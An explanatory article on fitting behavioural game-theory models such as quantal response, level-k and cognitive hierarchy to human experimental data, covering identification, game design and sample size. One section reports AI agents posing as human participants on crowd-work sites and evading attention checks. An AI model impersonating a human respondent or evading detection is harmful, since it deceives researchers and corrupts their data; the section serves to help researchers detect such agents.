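# Estimating behavioural game models from human-subject data: sample size, identification and comparison with rival models

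## The models and the parameters to be estimated

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its standard prediction, Nash equilibrium, assumes that every player picks the best available action and correctly foresees what the others will do. People in experiments often do neither, especially when they first meet a game. A behavioural game model instead predicts a probability for each action from the game and a few parameters. These are numbers that describe how noisily people choose, how many steps ahead they reason, or how they value money. The game does not specify these numbers, so an analyst has to estimate them from choices that people made, usually for small sums of money, in a laboratory or on a crowd-work site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

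Some analysts want the estimates for prediction. *The collective wisdom of behavioral game theory* fits several models to each subject's choices in all but one of a set of games, then scores their predictions for the remaining game. Others want to measure a preference. Fudenberg and Liang (2019), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, estimated a parameter that they interpreted, with some caution, as dislike of risk. Still others want to test an explanation. Experimenters had suggested that players in disclosure games often withhold private information that theory predicts they will reveal because their reasoning is shallow. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information unraveling and limited depth of reasoning*, tested that explanation by comparing simultaneous moves with a variant in which decisions are essentially sequential. An analyst who wants to report that people reason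 two steps ahead needs parameters with a clear meaning, which prediction alone does not require.

Camerer and Ho (2015), in *Behavioral Game Theory Experiments and Modeling*, sort the field's models into four groups. One relaxes the assumption that players correctly predict each other's choices, one adds noise to those choices, one describes learning over repeated play, and one changes what players care about. The models defined below concern first encounters, so they do not include learning models, which need data from past rounds.

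### A game and its equilibrium

A normal-form game specifies the players, the actions available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. Each player chooses once, without seeing the others' choices. The game below has two players with three actions each, T, M and B. It is symmetric, meaning that both players face the same payoff table, so only one player's payoffs need to be shown.

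| Own action | Other plays T | Other plays M | Other plays B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 25 | 30 | 100 | 51.67 |
| M | 40 | 45 | 65 | 50 |
| B | 31 | 0 | 40 | 23.67 |

The game comes from the laboratory data that Fudenberg and Liang reanalysed. In the experiment, 44% of choices were T, 52% were M and 4% were B.

The expected payoff of an action is the sum of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If a player believes the other will choose T, M and B with probabilities $q_T$, $q_M$ and $q_B$, then T has an expected payoff of $25q_T + 30q_M + 100q_B$. A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. The expected payoff of T minus that of M is $50q_B - 15$, so T is better than M only if the player thinks the other will choose B more than 30% of the time. B is never a best response, because M has a higher payoff whatever the other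 player chooses.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. A strategy may be a single action or a random mixture of actions. In this game, a player who expects the other to avoid B will choose M, and M is also the best response to M, so the only equilibrium is for both to play M. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) treats equilibrium as two assumptions: players respond rationally to their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct. Players can learn correct beliefs from experience with similar games. Players facing that kind of game for the first time can reach correct beliefs only by reasoning, and the reasoning required is often implausibly elaborate. The main behavioural models differ in which of the two assumptions they drop.

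### Quantal response

Quantal response gives up exact best response. Players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and a mistake becomes rarer as it becomes more expensive. Nearly all applications use the logit form, in which a player chooses action $a$, with expected payoff $u(a)$, with probability

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{\exp[\lambda u(a)]}{\sum_{a'}\exp[\lambda u(a')]}$$

where the sum runs over all the player's actions. The precision λ sets how strongly choice responds to payoff differences. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely; as λ grows without limit, the player always picks the best one. At λ = 0.1 a gap of ten points makes the better action about 2.7 times as likely as the worse.

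A player who believes that the other chooses uniformly at random expects the average payoffs in the last column of the table. With λ = 0.1, this player chooses T, M and B with probabilities of about 0.52, 0.44 and 0.03. The player is almost indifferent between T and M because their averages differ by only 1.67 points, but rarely chooses B because its average is 28 points lower than T's.

*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) allows for two common interpretations of the noise: players' limited rationality, or influences on their payoffs that the analyst cannot see. The formula is the same in both cases. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, stress that its parameter, λ, is measured per unit of utility. If every payoff is multiplied by ten, the λ that gives the same behaviour falls by a factor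 of ten, for example from 0.1 to 0.01. Adding a constant to every payoff leaves λ unchanged. An estimate of λ from an experiment that paid in cents therefore can't be meaningfully compared with one from an experiment that paid in euros until the units are converted.

The logit formula also requires beliefs about the other player. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, kept Nash equilibrium's assumption that these beliefs are correct. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a set of choice probabilities in which every player responds quantally to the others' actual probabilities, including their noise. It is a fixed point, meaning that calculating expected payoffs from these probabilities and entering them in the logit formula gives the same probabilities.

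In the example game a few rounds of arithmetic find it. Start from uniform beliefs at λ = 0.1, and the response is the one just given: 0.52, 0.44 and 0.03. Against an opponent who plays like that, B is now too rare to make T attractive, and the response moves to 0.20, 0.75 and 0.06. After a few more rounds the numbers stop moving, at about 0.19 for T, 0.79 for M and 0.02 for B. (Repeated substitution of this kind happens to work here. In other games it can fail to settle.)

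A QRE exists for every normal-form game and every λ, but some games have several at the same λ. Analysts then usually use the one on the principal branch, the curve of equilibria that begins with uniform play at λ = 0. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that QRE approaches Nash equilibrium as the noise vanishes. The logit version has one free parameter, λ, and the logit form limits the behaviour the model can fit. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that QRE with unrestricted noise can reproduce any behaviour in a single game.

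### Levels of reasoning

The other family assumes, at least as a starting point, that players best respond to their beliefs, but it allows those beliefs to be wrong. Its best-known evidence comes from a guessing game. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, asked groups of 15 to 18 people to name a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for whoever came closest to a fraction *p* of the average. For *p* below 1, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to name 0, but nobody named 0 in the first round when *p* was one half or two thirds. Someone who expects an average of 50 should name about 50*p*, someone who expects others to reason that way should name 50*p*², and so on. Almost half of the first-round choices in those sessions were near 50*p* or 50*p*², and only 6 to 10% were at the third step or beyond.

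A level-k model generalises the pattern to any game. It starts from a level-0 rule, which is the assumed behaviour of a player who does not reason about others. In most applications this is uniform random choice. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. Level 0 matters even if nobody in the population follows it, because level-1 players assume their opponents do, and the behaviour of every higher level depends on that of level 1. Crawford and colleagues note that estimates of the share of level-0 players are usually zero or close to it.

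In the example game, a level-1 player chooses T because it has the highest average payoff. A level-2 player expects the opponent to choose T. Against T, the payoffs are 25 for T, 40 for M and 31 for B, so the level-2 player chooses M. Players at level 3 and above expect M and also choose M.

In this form, the model predicts one choice with certainty for each level. Real players will contradict this, so versions used for estimation add errors. *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2017) uses a population of levels 0, 1 and 2 with shares $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ that sum to one. A level-1 player departs from the best response with probability $\varepsilon_1$ and a level-2 player with probability $\varepsilon_2$, choosing each inferior action with equal probability. Players do not account for errors made by lower levels. The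 predicted frequency of an action is its average probability across levels, weighted by their shares. The four free parameters are $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$.

Papers define the level-k model differently, so a published "level-k estimate" is hard to interpret without knowing which version the analyst fitted. Healy and Park (2022), in *Model Selection Accuracy in Behavioral Game Theory*, fit each person separately, so the level *k* is a parameter. In their model, a player follows the best response with probability 1 − ε and otherwise makes a logit choice with precision λ. This gives three parameters per person (*k*, ε and λ) and no population shares.

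A level-2 player who thinks that everyone else is exactly level 1 holds a rather odd belief. The cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, lets each player respond to a mixture of all lower levels. The shares of the levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

$$f(k)=\frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!}$$

The share of level *k* divided by the share of level *k* − 1 is τ/*k*, which shrinks as *k* rises. Camerer and colleagues chose the distribution for this property because they expected fewer people to take each further, harder step of reasoning. A level-*k* player knows the relative sizes of the groups below, but ignores the possibility that anyone else reasons as far or further. Only level 0 randomises, apart from ties, so its choices also serve as the model's error term. The only free parameter is τ, and Camerer and colleagues proposed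 1.5 as a value that should work for many games, though Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimate from other data was nearer 0.55.

With τ = 1.5, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 44% at higher levels. A level-2 player in the example game believes that 40% of opponents are level 0 and 60% level 1. Only level-0 players choose B, and they do so a third of the time, so the level-2 player puts $q_B$ at 0.13. This is well below the 0.3 that would justify T, so level 2 plays M, as do higher levels. Across all levels, the predicted shares of choices are 0.41 for T, 0.52 for M and 0.07 for B.

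### Combining noise with levels

Stahl and Wilson had already combined the two ideas in *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (1994). In *On Players′ Models of Other Players* (1995), they tested a family of five boundedly rational types on symmetric games with three actions, like the example here. Wright and Leyton-Brown call the 1994 model quantal level-k (QLk) and define it in four steps.

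Level-0 players choose uniformly at random. Level-1 players respond quantally to level 0, with precision $\lambda_1$. Level-2 players believe that others respond quantally to level 0 with precision $\lambda_{1(2)}$, and they respond quantally to that belief with precision $\lambda_2$. Because $\lambda_{1(2)}$ need not equal $\lambda_1$, a level-2 player may think level-1 players are more or less careful than they really are. Stahl and Wilson interpret $\lambda_{1(2)}$ more loosely, so that a low value can also represent the belief that some opponents are level 0. The model has five free parameters, the shares $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ and the three precisions.

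With all three precisions at 0.1, the levels repeat the first rounds of the search for the QRE, so the arithmetic for the example game is already done. Level 1's choice probabilities are 0.52, 0.44 and 0.03. Level 2's are 0.20, 0.75 and 0.06, which is not far from the equilibrium.

The table gives each model's parameters and its predictions for the example game. The parameter values are illustrative, not estimates from a full data set.

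| Model | Free parameters | Values used | T | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | none | | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Logit QRE | λ | λ = 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Level-k | $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2$ | shares 0.40 and 0.48, no errors | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy | τ | τ = 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Quantal level-k | $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \lambda_1, \lambda_2, \lambda_{1(2)}$ | shares 0.75 and 0.25, every precision 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
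| Play in the experiment | | | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

All these formulas treat a point as a unit of utility, but players may not value points that way. Fudenberg and Liang replace each payoff *u* with $u^r$ (they write the exponent as α). With an exponent below 1, utility rises less than proportionally with the payoff, as it would for someone who dislikes risk. They estimated an exponent of 0.625 for the laboratory games. At that value, a level-1 player in the example game no longer prefers T, because the exponent shrinks the advantage T gets from its single payoff of 100. The average utility of T is then 11.21, compared with 11.47 for M. An analyst can add the exponent to any of the models, but this adds one more free parameter.

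### Likelihood and identification

The likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the observed choices at given parameter values. Write θ for the parameters, and suppose that each of *N* players makes one independent choice, player *i* choosing $a_i$ in game $G_i$. Then

$$L(\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Pr(a_i\mid G_i,\theta)$$

Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the θ that maximizes this product. Because a product of many probabilities is tiny, analysts work with its logarithm, which is negative. Values closer to zero indicate a better fit.

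Suppose 100 people played the example game and chose in the same proportions as the real subjects, with 44 choosing T, 52 choosing M and 4 choosing B. Under QRE with λ = 0.1, the log-likelihood is 44 ln 0.193 + 52 ln 0.789 + 4 ln 0.018, or about −100.8. It rises to −88.6 at λ = 0.07 and −87.3 at 0.06, then falls to −87.8 at 0.05, so the maximum likelihood estimate is close to 0.06. Uniform random choice gives a log-likelihood of −109.9.

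A level-1 model without errors would have no score, because it gives M a probability of zero. A single choice of M then makes the whole product of probabilities zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Camerer and colleagues cite this problem as a reason to let level 0 randomise over every action. Any model meant for estimation needs some way to give every action a positive probability.

A model's parameters are identified if only one set of values could have produced the true choice probabilities. This definition assumes that the analyst knows those probabilities exactly, as if from an unlimited number of players, so a larger sample of the same kind cannot help if the parameters are not identified. A model can then still have a high likelihood, but its parameter estimates may not be meaningful.

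Logit QRE does well by this standard when the payoffs are known. Bland and Turocy point out that any set of QRE probabilities other than uniform play belongs to exactly one λ. Uniform play is a QRE at every λ in games where it is also a Nash equilibrium, such as pure coordination games.

Level-k's parameters cannot be identified from a single game. The model has four parameters, but the three observed frequencies must sum to one, so they provide only two independent numbers. The values in the table reproduce the observed play exactly, with 12% of players at level 0, 40% at level 1, 48% at level 2 and no errors. So does a population with nobody at level 0, about 45% at level 1, 55% at level 2 and an error rate of 8% at both levels. No amount of data from this game could therefore establish whether any players were at level 0, choosing without thinking about the others. Quantal level-k, with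 five parameters, matches the same frequencies to two decimal places with three quarters of the population at level 1.

One difficulty in interpreting these numbers is that different models often predict the same action. Levels 2 and 3, Nash equilibrium and a risk-averse level 1 all predict M here, so the 48% could come from any mix of them. Healy and Park had the same problem in simulations with twelve games, where models based on iterated best response made such similar predictions that it was often impossible to pick a single winner.

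Noise makes the remaining differences harder to detect. At λ = 0.1, a quantal level-1 player chooses M 44% of the time and a quantal level-2 player 75% of the time, so observing one choice of M raises the odds of level 2 over level 1 by a factor of only 1.7. More choices by the same person in the same game would gradually distinguish these two levels. But error-free level-2 and level-3 players choose the same action in this game, so distinguishing them requires a game in which their actions differ.

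## Choosing the games and recruiting the players

The choice of games comes before the choice of sample size, because adding players does not help distinguish models that predict the same choices in those games. The analyst can compare most games before anyone plays them.

### Finding games that separate the models

The analyst first lists the candidate models and, for each, a range of parameter values that earlier estimates or a pilot make plausible. The analyst then computes each model's predictions in every candidate game, at several points across its range, and measures how far apart the models' predictions are. A simple distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' predicted probabilities. It is 0 when the models predict the same frequencies and 1 when no action has positive probability under both. The analyst keeps the games in which this distance is large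 between the models the study is meant to compare.

In the running game, levels 2 and 3 both choose M, but changing one payoff is enough to separate them. Level 3 expects M, so only the payoffs against M matter to it: 30 for T, 45 for M and 0 for B. Raising B's payoff against M from 0 to 50 makes B the best response for level 3. Level 1 still chooses T, because B's average payoff rises only to 40.33, still below T's. Level 2 still expects T and chooses M, so the three levels now choose different actions. Raising T's payoff against M from 30 to 50 would also separate levels 2 and 3, but level 3 would then choose T, the same action as level 1.

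Noise complicates this. Suppose players make logit errors with precision λ but believe that players one level below them make none. The table gives the distances for several values of the altered payoff.

| Payoff of B against M | Levels 2 and 3, λ = 0.05 | Levels 2 and 3, λ = 0.1 | Levels 2 and 3, λ = 0.2 | Levels 0 and 1, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
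| 50 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 65 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| 80 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.03 |

At λ = 0.05, the change to 50 makes levels 2 and 3 harder to distinguish. Level 3 gains only five points by choosing B over M, so noisy players split between the two. In the original game the two levels at least choose B by mistake at different rates, because it earns a level-2 player nine points less than the best action and a level-3 player 45 less. A payoff of 65 improves on the original at all three values of λ. At 80 the levels separate further, but the three actions have almost the same average payoff, so a noisy level-1 player looks like someone choosing at random. A single game seldom separates every pair of models well, so most designs use several.

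Another common distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

where *P* is the true model and *Q* a rival. It is the average amount by which one choice raises the log-likelihood of *P* above that of *Q*. If the players are at level 3 with λ = 0.1, each choice favours level 3 over level 2 by 0.25 on average in the original game and by 0.82 when the altered payoff is 65. The odds grow by a typical factor of 1.3 per choice in the first case and 2.3 in the second.

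### Guessing games with recognisable answers

A game with three actions can separate at most three error-free predictions. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, avoided this problem by letting players choose among hundreds of numbers. Each player had a lower limit, an upper limit and a target, and earned more the closer their guess was to their target multiplied by their partner's guess. The limits and targets varied across 16 games.

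In one game, a player with limits of 300 and 900 and a target of 0.7 faced a partner with limits of 100 and 900 and a target of 1.3. A level-1 player expects the partner to guess 500, the midpoint of the partner's range, and so guesses 350. A level-2 player expects the partner to guess 1.3 times 600, or 780, and so guesses 546. A level-3 player guesses 318.5, and the equilibrium guess is 300. Across all the games, any two of the decision rules that Costa-Gomes and Crawford considered predict different guesses in at least eight games, and in 11⅔ on average.

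A player's 16 guesses therefore form a pattern that someone using another rule would be very unlikely to produce. Of 88 subjects, 43 matched one rule to within half a point in at least seven games: 20 matched level 1, 12 level 2, three level 3 and eight equilibrium. The design also avoids a problem in the running game, where a risk-averse level-1 player makes the same choice as a level-2 player. In these guessing games, the best response to uniform beliefs is the target times the midpoint, whatever the player's attitude to risk.

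The other 45 subjects were harder to classify, and rounding may be one reason. *Application: Level-k models*, a textbook chapter that refits the data, notes that nearly all guesses were multiples of ten. All 16 of level 1's predicted guesses are multiples of ten, but only seven of level 2's are, so a level-2 player who rounds will match the prediction exactly in fewer games than a level-1 player who rounds. The chapter divides the choices and limits by ten and rounds them before fitting. A designer could instead choose limits and targets so that every rule predicts round numbers.

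### Sixteen centipede games

In a centipede game, two players alternate, each choosing to "take" or "pass". Taking ends the game. A player who passes can earn more if the game continues, but earns less than by taking now if the opponent takes on the next turn. In equilibrium the first player takes immediately, but few people do so in the best-known versions. Altruism, noise and shallow reasoning could each explain why they pass.

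Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola (2016), in *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, showed that the two standard versions barely distinguish these explanations. Most of the models predict stopping in the middle or late in the game when the total payoff grows quickly, and early when it stays constant. They therefore designed 16 games, including the two standard ones, with totals that rose, fell, stayed constant or changed direction. Each of the 151 participants played all 16 games in the same role.

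They measured separation as the share of 32 decisions (16 games in two roles) in which two models predict different strategies. Levels 1 and 2 differ in 60% of these decisions, and levels 2 and 3 in 54%. QRE gives every strategy some probability, so they used its most likely strategy at λ = 0.38 as its prediction, which differs from that of each of the three levels in 52 to 66% of decisions. They took that λ from their later estimates, so the QRE figures show only in hindsight how well the design separated the models.

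The choice of game strongly affected the apparent result. Equilibrium predicts that first movers take at once. Only 4% did so in the standard game with a growing total. In one of the games with a falling total, 64% did, but several other models also predict that choice there. Across all the games, one of the main estimates put 57% of players at levels 1 to 3, 28% in QRE and 9% in equilibrium.

The games rarely distinguished selfish equilibrium players from players with mild social preferences. Mild altruism, with a weight of 0.22 on the other player's payoff, predicts a different choice from selfish equilibrium in only 14% of decisions, and mild dislike of inequality does so in only 5%. When Iriberri and colleagues let the strength of these preferences vary in the same specification, the share of equilibrium players fell from 9% to 1%, and the two social-preference types accounted for 14%.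 The shares of level-k and QRE players hardly changed. The data can therefore support a claim about shallow reasoning, but not about whether the remaining players were selfish.

### Searching for the best design

Researchers can use a computer to search for informative games. Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2020), in *Optimal design of experiments to identify latent behavioral types*, did this for a game in which only one player knows the state of the world. The informed player either stops, which gives both players a fixed payoff, or lets the other player choose between two actions whose payoffs depend on the state. The largest payoff and the probability of one of the states together define a design.

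An earlier draft, *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain* (2018), describes the search over 400 combinations of these numbers. For each combination, the procedure computes the probability of possible data sets under three models, averages over the models' unknown parameters, and scores the design by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between one model and a mixture of the other two. With ten players and three rounds there are about 35 trillion possible data sets, so the procedure samples likely ones. Balietti and colleagues also asked experts to choose designs. When they ran five designs with real players, the optimised design needed significantly less data than the experts' choice to distinguish the models.

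The three original models fitted unevenly across the five experiments, so Balietti and colleagues added a simple reinforcement-learning model, in which players repeat actions that have earned high payoffs, and it explained the data best. An experimental design is optimal only for the models it was chosen to compare. In *Game Design for Eliciting Distinguishable Behavior*, Yang, Leqi and colleagues (2019) use a set of psychological traits instead of a list of models. They search for games that maximise the mutual information between traits and behaviour, which is how much a player's choices reduce uncertainty about that player's traits.

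The best design also depends on parameters that nobody knows before the experiment. In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a cognitive hierarchy model's prediction that people stop later when they choose a complete plan from a short menu than when they decide move by move. They first ran a pilot with sixteen participants, estimated the model's parameter τ at 1.25, and used that value to choose the payoffs. For each of three classes of centipede game, they picked one payoff setting with a large predicted effect and one with a small effect. In the class where the two settings differed most, the largest predicted gap between the cumulative distributions of stopping points under the two methods was 0.46 in one game and 0.07 in the other.

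They then ran the six games with 192 participants. The main data gave the same τ of 1.25, but the games chosen for their large predicted effects did not show them. Players stopped 0.12 stages later on average in those games and 0.17 stages later in the games predicted to have small effects. The model used for the design assumed that every player above level 0 best responds without error. When Hu and colleagues refitted the pilot data with quantal responses, the new estimates predicted large effects in a different pair of games, and the main data matched this prediction. They made it after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. But it fits the table above, where adding noise changes which payoff separates the levels best, so a designer should include noise in the predictions from the start.

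### Feedback and the form of the choice

Estimating a model of first encounters requires data from players who have not yet learned how others behave. With repeated play and feedback, even a crude learning rule can lead people to equilibrium, and late rounds then give little evidence of how they first reasoned. Costa-Gomes and Crawford therefore gave subjects a new partner in each game and withheld all results until the end. Subjects could still learn by reflection, so they also played one symmetric game twice, third and twelfth in the sequence. Their guesses did not differ significantly between the two, although two of the 88 subjects seemed to move from level 1 to level 2 after the first few games.

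Repeated play familiarises people with the rules, which reduces noise, and gives them a chance to form the correct beliefs that QRE assumes. An analyst who has only repeated data can fit the level models to the first round, as in Nagel's guessing game, but this discards most of the observations.

In games with several moves, the experimenter must also decide whether to have participants play move by move or to ask them for a full plan in advance (the strategy method). In move-by-move play, an early stop hides what both players would have done later. Hu and colleagues observed 1,152 cases of a participant playing a game move by move, and only 730 revealed that participant's whole plan. The missing plans are not a random sample. Iriberri and colleagues, who asked for plans, point out that in move-by-move play the experimenter sees the full plans of people who stop early but not those of their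 opponents, which could inflate the estimated share of equilibrium players. Move-by-move play also gives participants feedback from one game to the next.

However, asking players for plans can change their behaviour. Hu and colleagues cite a survey of 29 comparisons between asking for plans and having players move in turn, of which 16 found no difference, four found one and nine had mixed results. In their own experiment, games ended at stage 4.00 on average when players picked from a menu of four plans and at stage 3.86 when they moved in turn. The move-by-move games always came last, so order may have contributed to the difference. In the cognitive hierarchy explanation, a level-0 player chooses at random, and so takes at the first opportunity half the time when moving in turn but picks the plan "take at the first opportunity" from a menu of four only a quarter of the time. Higher-level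 players expect this and wait longer when choosing from the menu. The behaviour implied by uniform random choice therefore depends on the list of actions, and the analyst should fit the model to the list that the players saw.

### Students, crowd workers and pay

Costa-Gomes and Crawford recruited students, preferably from quantitative courses, and turned away almost everyone who had studied game theory. This reduces noise and keeps out people who know the textbook answer, but the estimated share of players at each level then describes numerate students. Crowd-work sites offer larger and more varied samples, but much less control over who answers and under what conditions. If λ is lower among crowd workers than among students, the crowd workers may reason less carefully, care less about small payments, or include more people who click at random. Giving both groups the same instructions, games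 and pay removes some of these explanations, though the same payment may matter more to one group than to the other.

Experimenters usually pay for a few games drawn at random. Costa-Gomes and Crawford paid for five of the 16, at four cents a point, and their main group earned about $41 each, including a show-up fee. Average earnings matter less than what a player loses by choosing differently. They calculated that an equilibrium player, given their own beliefs, would lose at least $12.05 over the experiment by switching to another rule's guesses. A level-2 player would lose $10.25, and a level-1 player only $1.22. Under quantal response, such weak incentives should make level-1 players the least consistent. But among the 43 players whose rule was clear, level-1 players matched their rule exactly in 68% of games and equilibrium players in only 54%, so the difficulty of the calculation probably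 mattered more than the money.

A comprehension test helps to separate confusion from shallow reasoning. Costa-Gomes and Crawford required one before the paid games, and about 20% of the recruits to their main treatment left at that point, nearly all because they failed. In separate sessions, they taught people a particular rule and paid them to apply it against a computer. A large majority could find the right guesses, including equilibrium ones, which suggests that the untrained subjects did not lack the ability. With screening this strict, the estimates apply only to people who pass the test, so a study should report how many failed.

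### Careless answers

Some people who pass a test still stop paying attention. If the model doesn't account for them, their choices lower the estimated precision. Suppose a fifth of the sample in the running game click at random and the rest are quantal level-1 players with λ = 0.1. The random clickers raise the share choosing B from 3% to 9%. Fitting the quantal level-1 model to the whole sample then gives a λ of about 0.06. If only 10% of the sample clicked at random, the estimate would still fall to about 0.075. Two groups of players may therefore have different estimates because they differ in attention, even if both respond to payoffs in the same way.

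One remedy is to count the careless players as level 0. This is harmless in a level-k model with free shares, because higher-level players do not take account of how common level 0 is. In a Poisson cognitive hierarchy they do, so counting careless players as level 0 changes the beliefs the model assigns to everyone above level 1. Suppose τ is 1.5, which makes 22% of players level 0, and a fifth of the population clicks at random whatever their level. The total share of random players is then 38%, and τ must fall to about 0.97 to match it. With that τ, the model implies that level-2 players expect half of their opponents to be random, up from 40%, although their reasoning has not changed.

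The alternative is to model a separate share of random choices, outside the hierarchy. To estimate it along with λ, the analyst needs games in which some mistakes reduce the payoff much more than others. A quantal player makes large mistakes less often than small ones, whereas a random clicker makes both equally often. It therefore helps to include a few games in which one action is dominated, meaning that another pays more whatever the opponent does, and the difference in payoff is large. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's subjects made dominated guesses 10% of the time, against 38% for random guessing, and 14 of the 88 did so in at least a fifth of the games. Dropping everyone who ever makes such a choice is risky, because it also removes attentive but noisy players and pushes the estimate of λ up.

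### Bots and language models

Another risk with crowd-work data is now that a language model may have chosen the action. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* distinguishes AI agents that take part in place of a person from people who consult a chatbot while taking part. Mechanical Turk and Prolific, another recruitment site, prohibit both, but nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used language models in some of their survey work, in a survey described by Stanford Graduate School of Business.

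Full agents seem to be rarer, except on Mechanical Turk. Prolific's researchers compared 5,200 participants on ten platforms and detected agents in at most 1% of responses outside Mechanical Turk, according to an open letter by the company's chief executive, Phelim Bradley. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, which probably covers the same comparison, gives a figure of 16% for Mechanical Turk. Prolific sells access to participants, so it has an interest in the result, and the count excludes any agents that escaped detection. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports two studies that trace most bad data to poor methods and fraudulent human participants, but it also describes AI agents as a growing threat.

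The usual attention and comprehension checks will not stop a capable AI agent. Bradley writes that when Prolific's researchers ran language-model agents through their survey, the agents scored at or above the human average on nearly every measure. An agent built by the political scientist Sean Westwood evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Checks that look at how a participant uses the page may do better. Prolific says its own version identified agents with 100% accuracy in testing, but Prolific has a commercial interest in that claim, and agents will change. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends combining measures by researchers, platforms and the wider research community.

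These studies concern surveys, where a suspicious writing style can give a chatbot away, but a choice between T, M and B provides no such clue. Chatbot use may also bias the estimates in a different direction from careless clicking. A chatbot that calculates expected payoffs would raise the estimated λ, and one that recognises a textbook game might play the equilibrium and appear to be an unusually deep thinker. Unfamiliar payoffs make recognition less likely. Recording how players gather information can also help. Costa-Gomes and Crawford hid the limits and targets behind boxes on the screen and logged the order in which each subject opened them. If the conclusion depends on a small group of apparently sophisticated players, the safest check is to run the same games with some participants in a supervised laboratory.

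## How many players, games and repetitions are needed

Fifty people who each play ten games make 500 choices, but those choices rarely carry as much information as one choice each from 500 people. Someone who is careless in one game is probably careless in the next, and someone who reasons two steps ahead probably does so again. More choices by the same people make the estimates for those people more precise, but the analyst needs more players to learn how much people differ and more games to learn whether an estimate holds for other payoffs. The number of games also affects which of several rival models performs best in a comparison.

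Bland, Conte and Moffatt, in *Experimental Data and Econometrics*, note that choices can be correlated within a person, a group that plays together, or a session. Standard errors that ignore this can be much too small, leading researchers to report effects that do not exist. The problem is worst when players see results and react to them. Data from twenty people who have watched each other play for an hour may be closer to one independent observation than to twenty. Analysts usually use clustered standard errors, which allow for this correlation, or resample whole players or sessions instead of single choices.

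### The precision of λ

Suppose a player chooses between two actions, and the analyst knows the player's beliefs and so can compute both expected payoffs. Call the gap between them Δ. Under logit choice, the player picks the better action with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\Delta}}$$

If players pick the better action *k* times in *n* independent choices, the log-likelihood is *k* ln *p* + (*n* − *k*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope with respect to λ is Δ(*k* − *np*), which is zero when *p* equals the observed share *k*/*n*. Its curvature is −*n*Δ²*p*(1 − *p*). A sharply curved log-likelihood leaves little room for other values of λ, and in large samples the standard error is one over the square root of the curvature's size:

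$$SE(\lambda)=\frac{1}{\Delta\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

With Δ = 1 and λ = 1, *p* is 0.73, and estimating λ with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 510 choices. With Δ = 1 and λ = 0.25, *p* is only 0.56 and a 10% standard error is 0.025, so the analyst needs about 6,500 choices. For a given percentage standard error, the number of choices needed depends only on the product λΔ.

| λΔ | Probability of the better action | Choices for a 10% standard error |
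|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 6,500 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 230 |
| 5 | 99% | 600 |

When the gap is small, choices are close to coin flips whatever λ is. When it is large, players make hardly any mistakes, and λ is estimated from how often they make them. The estimate is most precise when λ times the gap is near 2.4, so if λ is about 0.1 per point, the ideal gap is 24 points. If the product is 5, the 600 choices would include only about four mistakes, too few for the formula to be reliable, and a sample with no mistakes would give an infinite estimate. An analyst who is unsure of λ should include gaps of several sizes.

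With more than two actions, the variance of the expected payoffs, weighted by the choice probabilities, replaces Δ²*p*(1 − *p*). For a quantal level-1 player in the running game with λ = 0.1, this variance is 23.6, so estimating λ with a standard error of 10% requires about 420 choices. Nearly all the information comes from the 3% of choices that are B. If the game offered only T and M, whose average payoffs differ by 1.67 points, the same precision would require about 14,500 choices.

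All these counts assume independent choices. Suppose instead that λ varies between people with a standard deviation of σ, and that each of *N* people makes *m* choices. The standard error of the average λ is then roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2+\frac{1}{m\Delta^2p(1-p)}\right)}$$

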